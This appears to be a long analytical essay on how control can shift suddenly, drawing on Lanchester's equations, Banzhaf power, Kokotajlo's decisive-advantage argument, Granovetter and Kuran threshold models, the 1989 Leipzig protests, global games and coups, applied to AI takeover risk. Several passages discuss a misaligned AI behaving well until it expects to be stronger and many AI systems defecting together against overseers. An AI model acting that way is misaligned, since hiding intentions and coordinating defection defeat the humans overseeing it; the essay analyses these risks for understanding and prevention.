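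If 1,010 soldiers fight 1,000 equally good ones until one side has nobody left, the number of survivors on the larger side is

√(1,010² − 1,000²) ≈ 142.

In these equations the larger force always wins, and an advantage of 1% is enough to destroy the enemy completely. A side with 1,100 soldiers fighting 1,000 would have 458 survivors. Hirshleifer notes that the equations therefore correspond to the contest success function with *m* taken to infinity. A side's chance of victory jumps from 0 to 1 as its strength passes the enemy's.

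Real battles are less predictable. The military historian T. N. Dupuy studied fighting between Allied and German forces in the Second World War, and his curves bend gradually, though they still turn close to the point where the two sides are equal.

The squared term means a force outnumbered two to one needs soldiers four times as effective to match its opponent. This may matter for AI because the owners of a system can copy it as fast as they can find computers to run the copies. An AI workforce could double in size without any system becoming more capable, and if it were ever in a contest of this type, its strength would quadruple.

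### Voting power

Votes have a threshold by design. The Banzhaf index measures a voter's power by counting the coalitions that would win with that voter and lose without them.

Suppose three people hold 49, 48 and 3 of a company's 100 shares, and a motion needs 51 to pass. Any two of them can pass it and nobody can pass it alone, so all three have equal power, even though one owns sixteen times as many shares as another. If the largest holder buys one share from the second, the holdings become 50, 47 and 3. The largest holder then has 60% of the power as measured by the Banzhaf index, and the others have 20% each. Buying one more share gives the largest holder 51 shares and complete power.

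If the same person had started with only 2 shares, against 49 for each of the others, they would still have had a third of the power. Their power would not have grown as they went from 2 shares to 49, and the whole increase would have come with the next two. Someone who judged the danger by how much power each earlier purchase had added would have seen none at 49 shares.

The index describes formal power and treats every coalition as equally likely. In a company with thousands of small shareholders who rarely vote, a person can usually take control with much less than 51% of the shares.

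### Kokotajlo's argument about soft takeoff

In Christiano's picture of takeoff, the runner-up should be nearly as capable as the leader, which makes a decisive strategic advantage less likely. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted Christiano's comparison of takeoff to a much faster Industrial Revolution. He still gave at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would be able to gain such an advantage if it chose to.

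Kokotajlo compared countries using Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has roughly a 90% chance of winning. He guessed that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above both Poland and the entire world of 1910. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and a fighter aircraft could shoot down planes thirty years older than itself until it ran out of ammunition.

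Elo ratings are another form of the contest success function. A lead of 400 points requires ten times the opponent's strength if *m* = 1, 1.8 times if *m* = 4 and 1.26 times if *m* = 10. Kokotajlo claims that thirty years of industrial progress gave a large enough advantage to win the wars of the time. He said he was not a historian, and the ratings are guesses. It is also much harder to govern countries than to sink the fleet they built.

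If progress becomes ten to a hundred times faster, thirty years of it will take between about four months and three years. Kokotajlo inferred that a lead that long could be enough to take over the world. He thought a lead of about a year was normal for large technology projects, and imagined that it might shrink to six months. He equated six months with 15 to 150 years of progress at the older pace, but his own conversion gives 5 to 50. A six-month lead equals thirty years of that progress only if takeoff is at least sixty times faster than the Industrial Revolution.

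In a simple model by Kokotajlo, a project can get far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Each project chooses whether to publish its innovations or hoard them, and can use everything that is public plus its own secrets. Suppose the leader makes 12 innovations a year and keeps them all, while each of four rivals makes 10 and publishes 8. After a year the leader can use 44 innovations (32 public and 12 secret) and each rival can use 34. The leader made less than a quarter of the innovations but is ahead by 10, and the gap grows by another 10 each year. It would grow faster if having more innovations helped a project make new ones.

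The leading AI project also has to keep its secrets and cover its costs. Kokotajlo expected spies and leakers to work at about their usual pace, since they would still be people inside human organisations. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the United States. Britain tried and failed to stop its early industrial machinery from leaving the country, but he thought an economy leaked far more than an AI project would. He expected investors, a parent company or a government to cover the project's losses for several years.

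### What Kokotajlo changed his mind about

Kokotajlo later added a note to the post saying that the original argument contained "a big mistake." He still thought a soft takeoff could lead to a decisive strategic advantage. But he concluded that his main argument supported almost the opposite conclusion, and that when a takeoff is distributed among many projects, an automatic force works against any of them gaining such an advantage.

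Suppose the leader is 100 innovations ahead of a rival that makes 100 a year, so its lead is one year. If AI then speeds up everyone's research tenfold, the rival can make those 100 innovations in about five weeks, and the lead shrinks to five weeks. The lead still equals one year of progress at the old speed. The speed-up doesn't turn it into ten years of such progress, because that would require the leader to be 1,000 innovations ahead.

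The original conversion works only if the rival does not speed up too. If each project speeds up only when its own technology reaches a certain level, the rival follows the leader's path a year behind, and the leader gets further ahead during that year. So the important question is who has access to the AI that does the research. METR's finding about Anthropic does not answer this, because it does not show whether the company's rivals had sped up as much.

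Kokotajlo still suspected that technology would speed up more than espionage and politics, which would make a decisive advantage more likely than in past periods of rapid progress. He was unsure whether this effect would outweigh the force he had overlooked.

### Whether rivals would combine

Coalitions are the traditional defence against a country that grows too strong. The contest success function gives a rough estimate of how much they can help. Suppose there are ten equally strong projects, *m* = 4, and one of them grows by 10% a month while the others do not grow. If the other nine compete separately, the growing project has an even chance of beating them all after about 6 months and a 90% chance after 12. If the nine pool their strength, it has an even chance after 23 months and a 90% chance after 29.

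The coalition delays the shift in control by about 17 months, which could be very valuable, but it doesn't make the shift more gradual unless its members use the extra time to grow too. Once the growing project's chance of winning reaches 10%, that chance still takes 12 months to reach 90%, the same as against a single opponent.

The members also have to act together. In Lanchester's equations, 1,400 soldiers easily defeat 1,000. But if the 1,400 arrive as two groups of 700, one after the other, the 1,000 destroy the first group and have 714 left, then destroy the second and have 141 left.

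Kokotajlo thought that AI projects would find it harder to form a coalition than countries do when they join a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking in person. A large coalition also contains more people who might leak its work to the leader. But if progress depends mainly on money, energy and computing power, a broad coalition will have more of all three than any single project, and a project that hoards its technology will fall behind because it gives up the revenue from selling it. The second view fits the past few years of AI development better, given how much companies have spent on computing power. If AI takes over the research, talented people will matter even less.

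A coalition can succeed in denying someone an advantage and still shift control. If a few executives or officials run it, they may gain that advantage themselves.

### Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest

A country might also become dominant through trade and investment, without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this route. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, the larger one keeps the same share of the total. But if AI can do nearly all work, output can pay for more AI and robots, which produce more output, and growth may accelerate. The essay models this with the equation

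*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size. A larger economy grows faster, so a small lead widens. Suppose the world splits into two blocs with 51% and 49% of output, which neither trade nor copy each other's technology.

| Growth in the larger bloc's output | Its share of world output |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| 10-fold | 58% |
| 100-fold | 84% |
| 1,000-fold | 98% |

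Change is continuous in this model, and the two blocs look nearly equal for most of the time. The larger bloc's output eventually becomes infinite, which real output cannot do. Nine-tenths of the way to that point, the larger bloc still has only 58% of the two blocs' combined output.

One country with less than half of world output could not win this way, because the others could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter of world output. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies already have more than half. A bloc that outgrew everyone else might also split. If 51 people out of 100 outgrew the other 49, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the other 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join, unless a shared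 ideology or some binding commitment held the bloc together.

In the essay, Tom Davidson treats the spread of technology as the most serious objection. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the country that leads in AI. An American company could earn a great deal by having its AI tell German workers how to build better robots, but the robots would then be in Germany. Competing AI companies would all want to make such deals. To prevent them, a government would have to forbid its own companies from making very profitable sales, possibly for years. Davidson thinks a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world if it made this effort, but he is unsure whether one would. Many economists also doubt that AI will accelerate growth much.

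*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, simulated two competing blocs under a wide range of assumptions. The leader starts between three months and two years ahead, and the model tracks the gaps between the blocs in AI quality, adoption and hardware. The follower's economy tended to converge with the leader's in only about 20% of runs. In about half of all runs, the leader's income became at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years.

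Sytsma makes clear that these shares are not forecasts. They depend on the ranges he chose for the model's parameters. One parameter determines whether a lead in AI quality shrinks or reinforces itself, and he drew its value uniformly between −0.3 and 0.5, so about five-eighths of the runs assumed a self-reinforcing lead. The model also leaves out alliances and the possibility that humans lose control of their AI.

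The study's results on timing depend less on how often each type of run occurs. Sytsma assumed that the follower restricted the leader's access to chips, supply chains and infrastructure once the leader's income was five times its own. Even the strongest restrictions prevented a 100-fold gap in only about 12% of runs where the lead in AI quality was self-reinforcing, compared with 93% of the other runs. A fivefold gap is easy to see, but in the self-reinforcing runs it is usually too late by then to do much about it.

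For a single company, the obstacle is physical capital, of which the world has around $400 trillion. Forethought calculates that a company which bought $1 trillion of robots and factories, then doubled them every month for nine months, would have $512 trillion. But the calculation's author expects a doubling to take about a year when AI first matches human abilities. He later raised his estimate of a company's chances somewhat, because it would probably start with more powerful AI, but he would still bet against the company. It would also need its government to leave it alone while it became an industrial superpower, which seems unlikely unless the government already depended on it.

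### Nuclear deterrence and preventive attack

A larger economy does not guarantee control over a country with nuclear weapons. In the discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace observed that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Either could respond to an invasion with nuclear weapons. Contest success functions leave this out because they model only who wins. A country with a secure second strike, meaning weapons that would survive an attack and let it retaliate, can make winning too destructive to be worthwhile, however weak it is otherwise. Davidson agreed that his essay should have addressed this, but replied that a country so far ahead economically would eventually have the technology to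 take away its rival's ability to retaliate.

Experts disagree about whether AI could give a country a reliable disarming strike. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), argues that it will give no country either that or a perfect defence. An attacker could never rehearse the attack under real conditions, and defenders can use decoys, move their weapons unpredictably and keep their systems off networks. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, published in June 2026, argues that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware tenfold, and that a country with a lead in AI could then build what it needed for a disarming strike faster than its rivals could build countermeasures.

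Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former official on the US National Security Council, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI's effect on nuclear deterrence mattered more for global security than its effect on economies or conventional forces. This seems right for contests between nuclear powers. But nuclear weapons do not protect a government from losing control to AI systems that work inside it, or to a domestic faction that uses such systems.

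A country that expects to lose its security may also attack while it still can. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to sabotage any state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance in AI, and they want to build a system of deterrence on this threat. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* replies that restraint, mutual assurance and resilience would be safer than threats of preventive war.

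A fast shift in strength gives the declining side a reason to fight even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a prize is worth 100, each side would lose 15 by going to war, whoever wins, and the declining side's chance of winning will fall from 90% to 10% over the next year. If it fights now, it can expect 90 − 15 = 75. If it waits, its rival will be able to expect 75 from fighting, and so will never concede more than 25. The rival could promise to concede more later, but it would have little reason to keep the promise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites the political scientist Robert Powell for the standard account of this problem and discusses how the United States could make such a promise believable. It finds this difficult if everyone is certain that the United States will gain overwhelming power.

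It is unclear how likely such attacks are. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range of opinion and the security researcher Zachary Burdette and his co-authors at the low end. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, treat the danger as depending on several variables, including the expected shift in power. Preventive sabotage could slow a leader down and give everyone more time, but it could also turn a slow change in relative strength into a sudden war. Sabotage works as a safeguard only if the rivals notice the shift before it is complete.

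### When control would pass gradually

Control would pass gradually if strength were not very decisive. With *m* = 1 or less, a side that doubles its relative strength from an even position raises its chance of winning from 50% to at most 67%, and its prospects never improve suddenly. In ordinary commercial competition, for example, a firm with slightly better products often gains a few customers at a time, and *p* is better read as its market share than as its chance of taking everything.

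Control would also change slowly if many rivals stayed in balance. Strong AI would then raise everyone's strength together, so relative strength, which matters in the ratio version of the formula, would hardly change. Widely available models and laws that prevent one company from buying up its competitors help create this balance. It would not last if one rival kept growing faster than the rest.

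Many separate contests can add up to a gradual change even if each is decided suddenly. Suppose control over a country consists of 100 matters, such as its courts, power grid and tax collection, and AI systems would suddenly take over each one on reaching a certain strength. If the required strengths are spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) over a tenfold range, AI systems whose strength grows by 10% a month would take over about four matters a month for two years, which would give people many chances to notice and respond.

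This holds only if the contests are independent. An actor that wins control of the army, or of the data centres that everything else runs on, can probably settle many of the other contests at once. Many AI systems might also defect together, which would combine their strengths in a single step.

Nobody knows the value of *m* for a contest between AI systems and the people trying to control them, and it probably varies between contests. It might be low for an attempt to win over public opinion and very high for a coup, in which officials try to join whichever side they expect to win.

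### Why relative strength is hard to observe

A steep contest success function would be less dangerous if people could measure relative strength accurately, because they would see the critical point approaching. But the history of war suggests that people often misjudge it badly. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about their relative strength, and end when the fighting leads them to agree.

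Fearon developed this idea in a 1995 article. War damages both sides, so if they agreed on the likely result, both could do better by settling beforehand on terms close to it. One reason they fail to settle is that each side knows things about itself that the other doesn't, and has a motive to bluff or hide its weapons. Suppose a prize is worth 100 and a war would do 5 worth of damage to each side. If both sides believe they have a 60% chance of winning, each will refuse any offer below 55. Together they would need at least 110, so no split of the prize can satisfy both.

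In decisive contests, a small error in estimating strength causes a large error in predicting the outcome. Suppose two sides are equally strong but each overrates itself by 10% relative to the other. Each thinks it has a 52% chance of winning if *m* = 1, which is close to the true 50%, but a 72% chance if *m* = 10. An outsider who knows the sides' relative strength to within about 20% could place the first side's chance between 45% and 55% if *m* = 1, but only between 14% and 86% if *m* = 10. The contests in which control can shift fastest are therefore also the hardest to predict.

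Measuring the relative strength of AI systems and the people overseeing them is harder still. Benchmarks of AI performance on set tasks are at best a guide to *x*, and they provide no information about *y*, which includes how quickly officials would recognise a problem and whether they would agree on what to do. Military planners can study past wars, but there is no record of earlier contests between AI systems and their overseers from which to estimate *m*.

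Strength can also be hard to see because a side with hostile intentions has a reason to wait. Patell and Guest point out that if the gains from overwhelming power are large enough, an aggressive state will behave well until it has that power, whatever it must give up in the meantime. Its good behaviour is then weak evidence of its intentions. Intentions can also change, because new people take office and because people may want different things once nobody can stop them. Patell and Guest are writing about governments, but their reasoning applies equally to a misaligned AI that expects to be stronger later. In either case, the number of attempted takeovers could stay at zero while the chance that an attempt would succeed rose from 10% to 90%.

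Uncertainty can discourage an attack or provoke one. A cautious actor whose chance of winning could be anywhere between 14% and 86% may decide not to attack, which is part of Fearon's case that nuclear deterrence will survive. But the political scientist Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a technology, so the fear of a disarming strike could start a war even if no such strike is possible. Observers may also misjudge whose strength they are looking at. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a private company, as an extension of American state power.

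Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection, thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which states are unsure of their rivals' capabilities, and that a faster, more open race could be more stable. Miles Brundage answers that racing leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety, even if it makes capabilities clearer. The two positions may be partly compatible, since developers could disclose more without going faster. But a state or company close to a decisive lead has the most to lose from disclosing it, so it is likely to become more secretive just when outsiders most need to know how strong it is.

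## Why many actors can change sides at once

Most of a government's strength comes from people who obey it. If its soldiers, police officers and clerks stop obeying, it can lose control within days, even though nobody has acquired a new weapon or skill. The formulas for two-sided contests leave this out because they take each side's strength as given.

An actor defects when it stops serving those it answers to and starts acting against them. Defection is coordinated when many actors defect at about the same time because they communicate, respond to a shared signal or reason alike. Social scientists have studied coordinated defection in riots, revolutions and military coups. Several of their models show how a gradual change in people's circumstances can lead many of them to change sides suddenly.

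### Granovetter's threshold model

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) considers choices that depend on how many other people have already made them. Its main example is joining a riot, which becomes safer as the riot grows because the police are less likely to arrest any one person. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person will.

Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold for the number of others who must be rioting before they join. The thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter,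 so the riot ends there. The two crowds differ only in one person's threshold, but a newspaper would probably describe the first as a mob of radicals and the second as law-abiding people with a troublemaker among them.

The outcome for any crowd follows from a short equation. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who are rioting after *t* rounds. Then

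*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)),

and the riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

The example might seem to depend on its neatly spaced thresholds, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds vary, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. At a standard deviation of about 12.2 it leapt to nearly 100. Applying his equation just below and just above that value gives these numbers of rioters:

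| Round | Standard deviation of 12 | Standard deviation of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 10 | 4 | 45 |
| 11 | 4 | 94 |

Both riots seem to be dying out at first. Even in the one that everyone eventually joins, only about one person joins in each of the third, fourth and fifth rounds. A pollster who measured the average threshold would find no difference between the crowds, and Granovetter doubted that anyone would think to attribute so large an effect to so small a cause.

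Chance also affects whether a crowd riots. If crowds of 100 gather at random in a city where thresholds are evenly spread from 0 to 99, 37% of them will contain no instigator, and another 14% will contain one instigator and nobody with a threshold of 1. So more than half of the gatherings will produce no riot or a single rioter, even though everyone would riot in a crowd that matched the city exactly. A city could have several quiet gatherings and then a large riot without any change in its people's attitudes.

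Friendships can also break the chain. In Granovetter's simulations, when people paid more attention to friends than to strangers, the crowd that would otherwise have produced 100 rioters most often produced one. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour makes the result less sensitive to the exact mix of thresholds. For example, someone with a threshold of 2 will occasionally join a single rioter, which continues a riot that would otherwise have ended. Real groups may therefore be more predictable than the crowd in the square. The bell-curve example is a better guide to large populations because its jump does not depend on any one person.

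### Kuran's theory of hidden preferences

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. Kuran's *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) explained where they might come from and why outsiders so rarely know them. People who dislike their government often pretend to support it while the opposition looks weak. Kuran calls this preference falsification and distinguishes a person's private preference, which would decide their vote in a secret ballot, from the preference they express in public.

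In his model, people gain from siding publicly with a popular party, and they also gain from being honest about their views. They ignore their own effect on who governs because one person's effect is tiny. A simple version shows how this creates a threshold. Let *S* be the share of people who publicly oppose the government, and let *x* measure how strongly one person privately opposes it, from 0 to 1. Siding with the opposition is worth *S* + *x* to that person, and siding with the government is worth (1 − *S*) + (1 − *x*). The person therefore opposes the government openly if

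*S* > 1 − *x*.

If everyone's private opposition to a government rises smoothly from 0.5 to 0.8 over ten years, the share of the population that must protest before anyone else wants to join falls from more than half to just over a fifth. But if nobody was protesting at the start, nobody does so during those ten years, and the government appears to have unanimous support throughout, even though by the end a smaller accidental protest would be enough to bring it down.

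Kuran used the theory to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. Early in 1917, Lenin predicted in a speech in Switzerland that people of his age would die before revolution came to Russia. The tsar fell within weeks. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, the CIA judged in a study that his position was very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. That December, Khomeini's aides were still looking for a country that would take him when his French visa expired.

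After a revolution, people reveal grievances they had concealed, and historians can then trace a long build-up that makes the outcome look inevitable. Some of those grievances are probably exaggerated, since supporters of the old government now have a reason to pretend they always opposed it.

The theory implies that revolutions are hard to predict. A country with no visible opposition may be stable or one accident away from a revolution, and people behave the same way in public in both cases. Anonymous surveys can reveal some of what people hide, if the government permits them and people trust that they are anonymous. But even accurate data on private opinions would not show how large an accident it would take to start a revolution, or when such an accident would happen.

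### Leipzig in 1989

The communist governments of Poland, Hungary, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and Romania all lost power or gave up their monopoly on it in 1989 or soon afterwards. Few people had expected this. Early in 1990 the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked East Germans whether, a year earlier, they had expected such a peaceful revolution. 5% said yes, 18% said they had expected it but not so quickly, and 76% said it had taken them completely by surprise. Hindsight usually makes people overstate what they foresaw, so the true level of surprise may have been higher.

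*Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (Lohmann 1997) reports that 500,000 people took part in East Germany's only revolt before 1989, in June 1953, which the government violently suppressed. Mass demonstrations were then unheard of for 36 years. People in Leipzig demonstrated every Monday from 25 September to 18 December 1989. Turnout peaked at more than 300,000 on 6 November, and the Berlin Wall fell a few days later. East Germany ceased to exist in October 1990.

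Other histories cover the weeks before the peak. The first two figures below come from *WE are the People!*, an online account of the protests. The others come from *The Triumph of Nonviolence in Leipzig (October 9, 1989)* and *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*, both on the site German History in Documents and Images; European History Online's *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig, 1989*; and Lohmann.

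| Monday | Usual estimate of turnout |
|---|---|
| 25 September | 5,000 |
| 2 October | 20,000 |
| 9 October | 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 250,000 |
| 6 November | more than 300,000 |

Opp (2012), in *Die Produktion historischer ›Tatsachen‹*, showed that the usual estimate of 70,000 demonstrators in Leipzig on 9 October is too low. In a survey of Leipzig residents, 26% said they had been there that day, about twice the share that estimate implies. Opp and a colleague then used photographs to work out where the crowd had stood. They measured an area of 41,500 square metres, which would have held between 124,500 and 166,000 people at three or four per square metre. The 70,000 figure came from four activists whom journalists had telephoned for a number. One guessed 50,000 and another 90,000, so they settled on a figure in between.

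The activists also supplied numbers in later weeks, and their press contact in Berlin used to tell them there must have been more people than the Monday before. The steady rise in the table therefore partly reflects what journalists expected. If Opp's estimate is right and the one for 2 October is roughly correct, turnout grew six- to eightfold in one week.

That week was also the most frightening. Hospitals had cleared wards and prepared extra blood, according to Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall*, and people feared a massacre like the one in Tiananmen Square four months earlier. Tens of thousands came anyway, and local leaders chose not to use the massed security forces. If they had decided differently that evening, 1989 might have ended as 1953 did. Thresholds and hidden preferences can explain why so many people were ready to march, but not why the security forces held back.

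*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) interprets the protests as a way for people to learn about their government. Each demonstration undermined the regime by making public some of what individuals had known about it privately. On this account, a crowd has political influence if it is larger than people expected, and the ordinary citizens in it are more persuasive than known radicals. Lohmann counted 42 demonstrations in five cycles between 1989 and 1991, and explained the eventual decline in turnout by the fact that the demonstrations had little left to reveal.

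In the final stage of the revolution, anyone could see the crowds growing from late September, and the government had two weeks between the first large march and the decisive one. The earlier growth in discontent, which had made the government so fragile, was much harder to see.

### When everyone has to guess what others will do

In Granovetter's model, people act in sequence, and each can see how many have already joined. But participants in a revolt often have to decide before they know who else will join, so what they expect each other to do can determine the result.

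Lohmann gives an example with ten people, at least three of whom must revolt to overthrow a regime. All ten would gain 1 from a new government, whether or not they took part. Each privately knows how much they would lose by revolting, which is equally likely to be any amount from 0 to 1. People revolt if that loss is smaller than the chance that their own participation will make the difference.

The example has three equilibria, meaning patterns of behaviour that nobody would want to depart from if everyone else kept to them. In the first, nobody revolts, because a lone rebel would achieve nothing. In the second, each person revolts with a probability of about 3.6%, and in the third, with a probability of about 28%. The regime's chance of falling is 0 in the first, about 0.5% in the second and about 57% in the third, although the people, their costs and their wishes are the same in all three.

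Lohmann used this example to criticise Opp, who thought that people join mass protests because they overestimate their own influence. She objected that people can rationally take part without making that error, and that East Germans surveyed a year after a successful revolution would naturally remember having felt influential. Opp replied that the surveys were better evidence of what protesters had believed than a formal model with unrealistic assumptions. Both could be partly right, because the model shows only that people can join without misjudging their influence, and these protesters may still have misjudged theirs.

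A model with several equilibria does not predict which one will occur. If only mood determines whether a country stays quiet or has a revolution, a small weakening of the government may have no effect.

### Global games

The economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme found a way to close this gap in 1993 with what they called global games, in which people are slightly unsure of the situation and each has slightly different information about it. Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin used the idea in 1998 to explain speculative attacks on currencies, which succeed only if enough speculators sell at once. The same reasoning applies to attacks on a regime.

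Let a regime's strength, *θ*, be the share of the population that must attack to topple it. Each attacker loses *c* whether or not the regime falls, and gains 1 if it does. The regime collapses by itself if *θ* is below 0, and survives even if everyone attacks when *θ* is above 1. If everyone knows that *θ* lies between 0 and 1, expectations about the attack are self-fulfilling. The attack succeeds if everyone expects it to, and nobody joins if everyone expects it to fail.

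If each person has a slightly inaccurate estimate of *θ*, people with very low estimates will attack whatever others do, because they think the regime is collapsing anyway. People with somewhat higher estimates know that others may have very low ones, so they expect some people to attack and do so too. The same reasoning works downwards from people with very high estimates, who won't attack because they think the regime is invincible. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off, and people attack if their estimate is below it.

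The regime's critical strength, *θ*\*, follows from the position of someone whose estimate is exactly at the cut-off. This person does not know whether most people have higher or lower estimates. With no other information to go on, they should treat every possible share of attackers, from none to all, as equally likely. The regime falls if the share is at least *θ*\*, which therefore has a probability of 1 − *θ*\*. At the cut-off, the expected gain from attacking must equal its cost:

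1 − *θ*\* = *c*, so *θ*\* = 1 − *c*.

With *c* = 0.4, the regime falls if its strength is below 0.6. A drop from 0.61 to 0.59 therefore brings it down, but an equal drop from 0.81 to 0.79 does not.

The cost of attacking affects the result in the same way. If the government raises *c* from 0.4 to 0.5 by threatening longer prison sentences, the critical strength drops to 0.5, and a regime with strength 0.55 becomes safe. It would be in danger again as soon as people stopped believing the threats. Something like this may have happened in East Germany, where Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms in the Soviet Union made protest seem less dangerous.

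How suddenly people defect depends on how accurate their estimates are. The next table assumes that errors follow a bell curve.

| Typical error in estimates | Share attacking at strength 0.61 | Share attacking at strength 0.59 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 56% | 64% |
| 0.02 | 40% | 77% |
| 0.005 | 4% | 99% |

In every row, the regime survives at a strength of 0.61 and falls at 0.59, but people's behaviour gives less warning when their private information is more accurate. With a typical error of 0.1, about 4% of people attack at a strength of 0.8 and 23% at 0.7, so an observer could see unrest building. With an error of 0.005, almost nobody attacks at 0.62 and almost everybody does at 0.59.

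In real revolts, unlike in the model, people can try more than once, they learn from each attempt, and many of the benefits also go to those who stayed at home. The exact formula depends on these details and on people starting with little shared information. Expectations can also tip at a critical point under other assumptions, and that point can be far from the one where the regime would collapse unaided.

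### Military coups

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup is mainly a coordination problem, rather than a small war that the stronger force wins. Most officers want to avoid a civil war and to end up on the winning side, so they back whichever side they expect the others to back. Singh drew this conclusion from about 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and data he compiled on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000.

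Expectations can outweigh loyalty because an officer may lose far more by being on the losing side than by acting against their convictions. Suppose the first means a loss of 10, through prison or execution, and the second a loss of 1. If *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, an officer who opposes it expects to lose 10(1 − *p*) + 1 by joining and 10*p* by staying loyal, and so does better by joining once *p* is above 55%. An officer who favours the coup does better by joining once *p* is above 45%. An announcement that moves everyone's estimate from 44% to 56% would therefore bring over both officers without changing their political opinions.

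Coup plotters often head for the broadcasting station because a broadcast can make them appear in control and certain to win. Singh found that successful coups were closely associated with the ability to create this impression. Generals have an advantage because they can call meetings and give orders, while lower ranks have to create the same impression without that authority. In Ghana in June 1979, soldiers freed Jerry Rawlings, a junior air force officer, from custody. He announced their revolt on the radio, and the government fell that day.

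The attempted coup in the Soviet Union in August 1991, another of Singh's cases, failed. Its leaders included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, so on paper they commanded nearly all the armed force in the country. But they did not arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, and their nominal leader's hands shook at a televised press conference. State television also showed Yeltsin defying them from the top of a tank. Commanders hesitated, some units went over to Yeltsin, and the coup collapsed in three days.

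In such evidence, it is hard to separate appearing to win from actually winning. A well-organised group with many secret supporters can more easily capture a radio station, but it might have won without it. The Soviet case is useful because the side that appeared stronger lost. Singh's interviews also provide evidence about what officers were thinking, which a count of successes and failures cannot.

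### Slow decline, failed attempts and public signals

Some regimes lose control slowly. Kuran excluded prolonged civil wars from his analysis because they bring social conflicts into the open over many years. The pace varied even in 1989. The historian Timothy Garton Ash said at the time that the change had taken ten years in Poland, ten months in Hungary and ten weeks in East Germany, and might take ten days in Czechoslovakia. The Polish trade union Solidarity had organised millions of people by 1981, survived martial law and negotiated with the government before it won an election. The opposition there was easy to see, although its overwhelming victory still surprised both sides. The later revolutions were faster, perhaps because each success changed people's expectations in the next country.

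Many people also react to a growing movement by staying at home. In a study of protests for and against the German party AfD, described by the University of Cologne, expecting higher turnout on their own side made left-wing activists about 6 percentage points more likely to take part, but right-wing activists about 6 points less likely. If enough people think a growing protest can manage without them, its growth slows. Attending a permitted rally is much safer than defying a dictatorship, so people may depend more on others joining them in the cases that matter most here.

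Failed coups are common and usually visible. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, and about half of them failed. A government that has survived one knows that some of its officers are disloyal. But failed coups come disproportionately from people who misjudged their chances or accepted poor odds. Officers who would join only a coup likely to succeed remain hidden, and there may be far more of them. A long period without any attempt is ambiguous for the same reason, as East Germany's 36 quiet years showed.

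Public signals can stop a cascade as well as start one. A signal is public if everyone receives it and knows that everyone else has received it, so it affects what people expect others to do as well as what they believe about the regime. In February 1981, Spanish officers seized the parliament in Madrid and held its members at gunpoint. King Juan Carlos appeared on television that night in military uniform and declared his opposition to the coup. Commanders who had been waiting to see which side the rest of the army would take then had good reason to expect it to stay loyal, and the coup ended the next day.

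A public event can also discourage people by revealing how few share their views. In a model by the political scientist Bueno de Mesquita, a small group of committed rebels uses violence, and ordinary citizens judge from it how widespread opposition to the government is. More violence than they expected suggests that many others are ready to revolt. By the same reasoning, a weak campaign suggests that few are, and people who might have joined do not.

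Strong public signals also weaken the prediction of global games. Morris and Shin, among others, later showed that if public information is precise enough compared with private information, the single cut-off disappears and several outcomes become possible again. A famous speech or a televised massacre could then lead to a revolution or to no protest, depending on how people expect others to interpret it.

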